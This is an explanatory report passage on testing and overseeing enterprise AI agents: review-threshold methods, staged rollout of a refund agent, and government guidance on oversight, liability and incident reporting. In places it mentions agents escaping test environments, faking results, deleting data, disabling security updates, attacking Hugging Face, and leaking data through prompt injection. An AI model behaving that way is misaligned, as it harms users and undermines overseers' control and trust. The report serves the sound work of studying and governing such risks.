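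More recently, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people in August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents already let some low-risk changes go live on automated test results alone. Another 24% were working towards this, while 42% expected to keep human review, up from 20% in July. The July and August surveys reached different, self-selected groups, so part of that increase may reflect differences in who answered.

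Passing a company's own tests is often not enough. Among the August respondents whose organisations tested before release, 61% said at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This is not the share of features that failed, because some companies released far more features than others. Many companies would also be slow to notice such a failure. In an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that only about a quarter checked the quality of live work in real time.

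People still make the final decision in some of the newest large deployments. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the power grid. Engineers review the results and decide. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

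### Choosing how much work to review

If people are going to check some of an agent's work, the company has to decide which part. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make this decision from test results. Their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), evaluates the agent and its human reviewers together.

The company first defines success for one kind of work, which may include following the right procedure as well as getting the right answer. It runs the agent on a representative sample of cases and records whether each attempt succeeded, along with any signal that could help decide which cases to review, such as the agent's stated confidence. It splits the cases at random into two groups and uses the first to look for the cheapest oversight policy that meets its target. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on the second group. If the policy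 fails, the company needs new cases to test a revised one, because a policy adjusted and retested on the same cases might suit only those cases.

In mathematical terms, the company chooses the policy π from a set of candidates Π that will

minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y and ρ(L(π)) ≤ B.

C(π) is the average cost per case, including the agent and the reviewers. R(π) is the chance that a case succeeds under the policy, whether the agent or a reviewer handles it, and Y is the success rate the company requires. L(π) is the loss a case causes. The function ρ summarises these losses, for example as the average of the worst 1%, and B is the highest value of ρ the company will accept. The condition on losses is optional, but it matters when some failures are much worse than others.

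The simplest kind of policy accepts the agent's result if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. The overall success rate is then

R = u × a + (1 − u) × h,

where u is the share of cases that go unreviewed, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that reviews the fewest cases while keeping R at or above Y.

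Suppose two agents each get 80% of cases right, reviewers get 90% right, and the company's target is 85% overall. The first agent's confidence doesn't predict its mistakes, so its success rate on unreviewed cases is 80% wherever the company sets the threshold. The company must review half of this agent's cases to reach the target, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%. The second agent's confidence discriminates better between its right and wrong answers, and it gets 84% right on the four-fifths of cases where it is most confident. The company needs to review only the other fifth, because 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 90% is just over 85%.

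### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 cases from a benchmark of clinical audits. In each case, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes or no, or give one of two verdicts for cases the evidence could not settle. They used 375 cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other 375 to test it. They required a success rate of 76% and assumed reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

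Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy without review but needed different amounts of it.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on unreviewed cases | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated success with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 95% lower bound on success with review | 79.7% | 82.6% |

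The first two rows describe the cases used to choose the threshold, and the others describe the test cases. The accuracy on unreviewed cases follows from the formula for R. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did, so more of its cases could go unreviewed, and it was still right more often on those cases. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work.

Both systems ended up well above the 76% target because Chatrath and colleagues required the lower bound on a policy's success rate, not just the estimate, to reach it. As a safety margin, they also chose each threshold to achieve 81% on the first group of cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed on new cases with this margin, but only 46% passed without it. GLM-5.2's policy sent only 10.9% of cases to reviewers and had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower bound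 was 72.5%.

An agent's confidence scores can also be too coarse to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them met the target. It met the target only by sending every case to a reviewer, which saves no human work.

### How far the result can be trusted

The target of 76% is low, because it is only about three percentage points above what the two systems achieved alone and allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to reviewers. The study therefore supports the method more strongly than it supports using these agents in clinical audits.

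Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, since no reviewers took part in the study. Under that assumption, no policy that used reviewers could succeed more than 90% of the time, because none of the agents did better than that on the unreviewed cases. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other assumptions, the difference between the two systems changed greatly.

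| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

Better confidence scores give almost no advantage when reviewers are perfect. Real reviewers could easily be right less than 90% of the time, given how many errors people missed in experiments on supervising agents. They would also get the cases the agent was least confident about, which may be the hardest for people too. A company can measure how often its reviewers are right instead of assuming a rate, and READY calculates how often they need to be right. Claude Sonnet 5's policy would still have passed with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4's needed 80.5%.

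The size of the difference also depends on the definition of success. When success required that the agent make no serious procedural error, 46.9% of GPT-5.4's cases needed review, compared with 41.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Comparisons at a single target can also mislead. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and better discrimination, but almost twice as many of its cases needed review because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

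Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to companies that build or use AI, and several of them created the clinical benchmark. Scale AI stands to gain if companies decide they need this kind of evaluation. However, the researchers did publish a result that contradicted their prediction that sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a reviewer would waste effort. A policy that did this needed slightly less review on average than one based on confidence alone (48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%). The agents were often wrong when they gave such verdicts, so a company may find in its own records a better signal than confidence.

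Reviewers can wait until the end of a clinical audit, but they need to check spending or file deletions before the agent acts. READY allows for people stepping in partway through a task, but testing an intervention policy requires rerunning the agent under each version of the policy. Chatrath and colleagues leave these tests to future work.

### How many trials does it take to rule out a rare failure?

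A few hundred cases are enough to estimate a success rate near 90%, but not to show that a disastrous error is rare. If an agent fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

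| Trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 26 | Above about 11% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% |

An agent that completes all 26 valid τ-bench airline tasks without a severe error could still make a severe error in one of every ten tasks. To show that the severe error rate is below one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

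The trials must be independent. Running each of 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs but not 130 independent trials, since an agent that succeeds once at a task will often succeed again. READY therefore counts repeated runs of a case as one case, and groups cases from the same patient or customer. The trials must also resemble real use, and someone must recognise the failures. If its checks detect only half of all severe errors, the company needs about 6,000 trials with no detected severe errors instead of 3,000.

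Checking 3,000 cases by hand takes 250 hours at five minutes per case. Mitchell and colleagues argue that thorough testing of agents over many steps is too expensive for most deployers. Preventing a severe error, or making it reversible, is often cheaper than proving that it is rare. If a payment tool blocks any refund larger than the original purchase, the company only needs to test that the limit works.

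### A refund agent, from shortlist to wider autonomy

Suppose an online shop receives 300 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. The agent would read the customer's message, find the order, apply the shop's rules, and pay or decline. The shop limits its refund tool to paying the card used for the purchase, and never more than the purchase price. The shop counts a case as successful if both the decision and the amount are right, and requires a success rate of 93%. It also defines one severe error, which is revealing a customer's details to someone else. This could happen because the agent searches for orders by name when customers have lost their order numbers.

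The shop gives the agent more freedom in stages. The numbers are invented, and another business would choose its own.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to continue | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Nothing at the shop | Few failures on a corrected customer-service benchmark, including in repeated runs | Failures on simple requests |
| Local tests | Handle past requests in a copy of the shop's system | A 95% lower bound of at least 93% on new cases | A lower bound below 93% |
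| Trial without live effects | Propose decisions on live requests | 3,000 requests with no severe error, and success still at 93% or more | Any severe error, after which the count restarts |
| Limited release | Pay refunds of up to £50 on 30 requests a day | Another 3,000 requests with no severe error | Any severe error, or five mistakes in a month's 60 random checks |
| Wider autonomy | Handle more requests or pay larger refunds | The same evidence for each new kind of refund | The same limits, or a change to the model, tools or rules |

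#### Shortlist and local tests

The shop uses the benchmark only to remove weak agents, then keeps three candidates. It ignores small differences between their scores, because an agent that scores slightly higher may need much more review.

For its local tests, the shop draws 800 requests at random from the past year, so that the sample includes the Christmas rush. Two experienced employees agree on the right answer to each, since some of the original decisions may have been wrong. The shop also writes a set of difficult cases, such as messages containing a prompt injection and payments that time out. It scores these separately because they are far more common in the test than in real life.

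The shop uses 400 of the past requests to choose a confidence threshold and the other 400 to test it. The best agent's confidence is above the threshold in 280 of the test cases, and it gets 272 of them (97.1%) right. When the shop tests its reviewers on cases with known answers, they get 92% right. The estimated success rate is therefore 0.7 × 97.1% + 0.3 × 92% = 95.6%. The lower bound for the unreviewed cases is 94.9%, which makes the overall lower bound 94.0%, so the agent passes. If the reviewers were right only 88% of the time, the overall lower bound would be 92.8%, and the agent would fail.

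#### A trial without live effects

Next, the agent works on live requests, but the scaffold records its proposed refunds and replies without sending them. Employees handle the same requests as usual, without seeing the agent's proposals, which might influence them. A supervisor examines every case where the agent and the employee disagree, and a sample of the cases where they agree, because both can make the same mistake. Ordinary software searches the draft replies for other customers' names and addresses.

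At 300 requests a day, the shop reaches 3,000 in ten days. This takes much less work than preparing 3,000 test cases, since the employees would have handled the requests anyway. But customers see only the employees' replies, so the trial cannot show how they would react to the agent or whether some would learn to exploit it.

#### Limited release

The shop now lets the agent reply to customers and pay small refunds. Each day the scaffold picks 30 small requests at random for the agent, so the shop can compare complaints about the agent with complaints about its employees. The scaffold holds each refund for 24 hours so that someone can cancel it. At this rate, the stage takes 100 days, which is long enough for many customers to notice a wrong amount on their card statements.

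The shop sends cases below the confidence threshold to a person and also checks some of the cases above it. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did something similar. They had a second model score the agent's responses, sent those with low scores to experts, and checked a random share of the rest. Without random checks, a company would not find out that its agent had begun to make mistakes with high confidence scores.

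The limit on mistakes should depend on the number of checks. The local tests suggest that about 3% of the agent's unreviewed decisions are wrong, which would mean about two mistakes in 60 monthly checks. If the shop steps back whenever it finds five or more, it will do so needlessly in about 3% of months while the error rate stays at 3%. If the rate rises to 10%, the shop will notice in about 73% of months. With more checks, it would detect the problem sooner, but employees would spend more time checking.

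#### Wider autonomy

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports this kind of gradual release. It advises developers to relax approval requirements, and so give an agent more autonomy, when data on the agent's performance justify it. It also advises deployers to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

Good results with £50 refunds do not show that the agent can handle £500 refunds, which involve different products and attract more fraud. The shop therefore repeats the trial without live effects for each new kind of refund. It also changes one thing at a time, because if it raised the spending limit and the number of requests together, it would struggle to tell which change had caused any new errors.

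Even after years of good results, the shop may keep reviewing its largest refunds, because the possible loss is much greater than the cost of a review.

### When to test again

How much testing a company must repeat depends on what has changed. Under READY's rules, a company that changes only its target, its reviewers' assumed success rate or the cost of a review can recalculate the policy from existing results. If it changes its definition of success, it can rescore the old runs if the records contain everything the new definition requires. If the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles change, the company must run the agent again and test the policy on new cases. The refund shop would have to do this if it expanded to another country or extended its return window from 30 days to 60.

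In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model in a live system while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. Some companies went back to the old model.

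The refund shop needs a new confidence threshold when it changes models, even if the new model is more accurate. The old model may have assigned 90% confidence only when it was usually right, while the new one assigns it to almost every answer, so the old threshold could let many more mistakes through. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues kept an old model running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agent's work. The shop could do the same, with the new model proposing decisions on live requests while the old one continues to pay refunds. It would also need a fixed version of each model from its supplier, since an automatic update could change the agent before the shop has tested it.

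The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* summarises a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a company that sells communications software. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after releasing it, most often because it had exposed customers' data. Among enterprises with the most mature rules for managing AI, the share was 81%. Better monitoring may have helped these companies find problems that others missed, so a withdrawal can be a sign that the controls worked. In 16% of cases, the company withdrew the agent because it could not work out what had gone wrong.

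An organization can withdraw an agent only if people can take over its work. If the shop dismisses its refund staff as soon as the agent succeeds, it will have nobody to handle 300 requests a day when it needs to switch the agent off.

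## What do governments ask of those who deploy agents?

As of December 2026, hardly any law specifies how a company must test an agent or how much freedom it may give one, so an online shop that releases a refund agent in stages does so by choice. Most of what governments have written about agents is guidance, which organisations can ignore without breaking the law. The binding rules are mainly general laws on contracts, negligence, consumer protection and personal data, which apply to the shop whether an employee or an agent pays the refund. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027.

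### Guidance from six cybersecurity agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses, and carries a disclaimer that they should not treat it as legal advice.

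The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

| Risk | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so a compromised component keeps its access |
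| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result, and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the error |

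The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, such as dropping a process that has little value. Each agent should have its own identity, the least access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the job is done. It should not be able to change its own permissions or write to its logs. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, such as deleting critical records.

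The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend this because current security tests can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real conditions. They consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" with these tests. The refund shop also puts reversibility ahead of efficiency by holding each payment for 24 hours, which makes its customers wait a day longer for their money.

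The guidance is less clear about what counts as low risk. It asks organisations to classify actions by their likelihood, impact and reversibility, but leaves them to set the threshold. It also describes agents as increasingly common in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are obviously low-risk. It relies on human approval for high-impact actions, even though people in experiments often approved dangerous ones.

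### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated it on 20 May with new advice on systems with several agents, agents from other companies and automation bias. The framework is guidance that recommends technical and organisational measures, and under which people remain ultimately accountable, according to another law firm's article, Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

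The framework has four parts. The first is for an organisation to assess and limit the risks before it deploys an agent. The organisation should consider how well the work tolerates errors, what data the agent can reach, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. The organisation can then restrict the agent's tools, set procedures for it to follow and prepare a way to take it offline.

The second part makes people accountable. The organisation assigns responsibilities to its staff and suppliers, chooses points where a person must approve an action, and checks whether that oversight works. The third covers technical controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before release, gradual rollout and later monitoring. The fourth deals with users' responsibility. People need to know when they are dealing with an agent and what it can do, and employees who work with one need training,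 partly so that they don't lose their skills.

The May version drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving firms such as PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* says the studies show other organisations how to apply the advice. One of the law firm's lawyers contributed to the additions. Such examples can show that companies are able to follow the framework, but showing that it reduces mistakes would require a comparison with companies that don't follow it.

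In the refund agent example, the shop's limits on the refund tool already cover much of the first of the four parts. For the second, the shop would make a manager accountable for the agent's decisions and agree with its supplier on who investigates faults. For the third, it would test whether the agent follows the refund rules and calls the payment tool correctly, then keep monitoring it after release. For the fourth, it would tell customers that an agent is handling their request and how to reach a person, and make sure its staff stay practised at handling refunds themselves.

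Singapore's approach is more permissive than the six agencies'. It asks organisations to match their controls to the risk, rather than to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This suits a company that has to use agents for some consequential work, but it also makes it easier for a careless company to justify what it already wanted to do.

### The EU's human oversight duty

The AI Act is binding law, and its Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

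Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning a clerk who has no time to read the agent's decisions, or no power to reject them, would not meet that requirement.

Whether these duties apply to an agent depends mainly on what it is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits, law enforcement and safety components of critical infrastructure. Some narrow tasks that do not materially influence a decision are exempt. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that books flights or pays ordinary refunds would not.

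This is a problem for general-purpose agents, because companies can use them in ways their developers did not plan. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small firm that bought an agent to organise its email and then used it to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for the system's design, documentation and testing. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

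Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists human oversight among the postponed duties. One reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment mainly changed deadlines and kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

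An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, addresses some of the same issues. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an employee approve whatever an agent recommends may therefore not exempt a company from the rule.

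### The US position

The United States had no general federal law on AI agents in December 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opposes "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. It does not require AI companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

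Federal work on agents consists mainly of voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agent programme, described in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), began in February 2026 and supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Identity here means a reliable way for an online service to determine which agent is calling, on whose behalf, and what it may do. In October, NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second part of a series on this subject. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects, and invited comments until 18 December.

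Existing consumer protection law binds companies that deploy agents. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 and can act against a company that misleads customers about an agent. It can also act against a practice that causes substantial harm, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

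In 2025, the FTC applied the rule on deception to Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found only 53% accuracy on general text. Under the settlement, Workado may not make such claims without reliable evidence. A supplier that advertises an agent as getting 95% of refunds right would need similar evidence. But the FTC does not approve agents before release, and it usually acts after a company has made a claim or harmed consumers.

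In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would set security standards for agents, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. At a House hearing on AI-driven cyber threats on 2 December, other members suggested that existing law might already provide suitable enforcement powers without new legislation, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

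### Who answers for an agent's act?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a customer cannot sue it. The organisation that uses the agent is usually responsible for the agent's actions, although an injured person may also have a claim against the developer or another supplier.

The best-known decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but in February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus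 interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Another case involved software that made binding trades. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused automated trading software owned by a company called B2C2 to sell currency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that doing so broke its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software.

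The court could do this because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same trades. A language model can respond to the same request in different ways, and its developer may never have considered the situation it is acting in. If an agent agreed to an absurd price, it is less clear whose knowledge a court would examine. The user who gave the instruction, the company that deployed the agent and the company that built it may each have known different things.

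Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Electronic transactions laws in nearly every US state also recognise contracts made by software without human review. A traveller whose agent buys the wrong ticket may therefore have to pay for it, unless the airline's terms or consumer law allow a cancellation.

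In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A person injured by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but other laws will usually cover purely financial losses, such as overpaying for a flight.

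These rules leave it unclear how developers and deployers share responsibility. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that senators and witnesses at a hearing on 30 September 2026 discussed how to hold developers liable. If an agent misuses a credential, a court might ask why the model ignored its instructions, why the deployer gave it that access, and why the service accepted the command. For now, how responsibility is divided between businesses depends largely on their contracts.

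### Can oversight laws make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as tools that assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. The policies rely on people to catch errors and correct unfair results, but research suggests that people generally cannot do this well. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and may introduce their own biases.

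A law that relies on such oversight can then legitimise a system that nobody should have deployed. Officials can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person, who may have had little time or information, while the people who chose the system avoid responsibility. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

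Green wrote about government algorithms that mostly advise people, but the argument also applies to agents. A company could satisfy a rule that simply requires human approval even if its employee approved every refund without reading it.

A law can require effective oversight instead of a person's mere presence. Article 14 of the AI Act uses the word "effectively", and Article 26 requires overseers to have competence and authority. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, proposes that institutions build in distrust of overseers, for example by having several people make decisions together and limiting how long they serve. If the duty of human oversight were abolished, companies might still deploy the same systems but leave nobody with the power to stop them. Some forms of oversight, such as cancelling an agent's credentials, do not depend on a person reading every action.

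This reply meets Green's objection only if somebody checks whether the oversight works. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or explicitly require anyone to publish the share they do catch. The technical standards could fill this gap, for example by calling for tests with planted errors. Without such tests, an inspector may be able to confirm little more than that the company has trained someone and given them a stop button, which is the situation Green criticises.

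### Incident reporting and independent investigation

Aviation authorities collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators find a common fault before it kills anyone. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed something similar for AI agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that it may also apply to deployers. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the government's preferred term for AI.

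The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, since the definition covers agents in use as well as in testing. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not. The agencies treat an action caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, and do not count the injection as the main cause of a control incident. If an injection made a booking agent send a traveller's passport scan to an attacker, the definition would not cover it, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident.

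The practices include telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also encourage companies to work with independent auditors and adopt policies on when to shut an agent down. Johnson notes that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress that leading companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because there are too many records for people to read.

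Some laws require incident reports, but they cover few deployments. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and deployers to inform providers of any they find. This duty will have little practical effect until the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Neither duty would normally cover a small company whose coding agent deletes its customers' bookings.

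Reports alone may not explain why an agent misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wants investigators to have broad access, including letting them run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

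The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows why the terms of access matter. According to METR's statement, republished by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They mostly studied one week of the agents' behaviour. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation process. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, but the investigators could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

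METR does this kind of work, so it has a stake in the proposal. Critics cited by Johnson also object that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations and should use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know how to reconstruct a break-in but may know less about what led a model to carry it out, so a serious case could require both kinds of investigator. Any outside investigator will need access to trade secrets and sometimes to dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to limit who takes part.

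A public body could compel companies to cooperate instead of relying on their invitation. Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, a bipartisan group proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, along with safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST is also considering how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users (NIST, 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*).

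### Measured reliability or procedures?

Most of these instruments ask for procedures. Where they call for measurements, they leave the required level to the organisation.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary | Continuous evaluation, with no required score |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Tests of task completion, rule-following, tool use and robustness, with no required score |
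| EU AI Act | Binding, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests against metrics and thresholds suited to the system's purpose, and a declared level of accuracy |
| US key practices for incidents | Voluntary | Controls, monitoring and drills, but no reliability score |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Binding | Evidence for any reliability claims the company makes |

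The AI Act comes closest to requiring measured reliability. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act does not set the thresholds, so two providers of similar recruitment agents could choose different ones, and a deployer would need to know how each provider had tested its agent before comparing them.

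Governments have good reasons not to set a single minimum success rate in law. A rate that is acceptable for sorting emails could be disastrous for paying benefits, and nobody can list all the tasks of a general-purpose agent. A required score would also encourage developers to train for the test. But a government could still require companies to measure and disclose their own results, including how often agents fail on a defined kind of work and how many errors reviewers catch.

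Procedures are easier to inspect, and some reduce harm even when nobody knows the failure rate. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether an agent's credentials allow it to delete backups. An approval step is harder to assess because its value depends on how well the reviewer performs. Singapore advises organisations to audit whether their human oversight works, but does not require them to.
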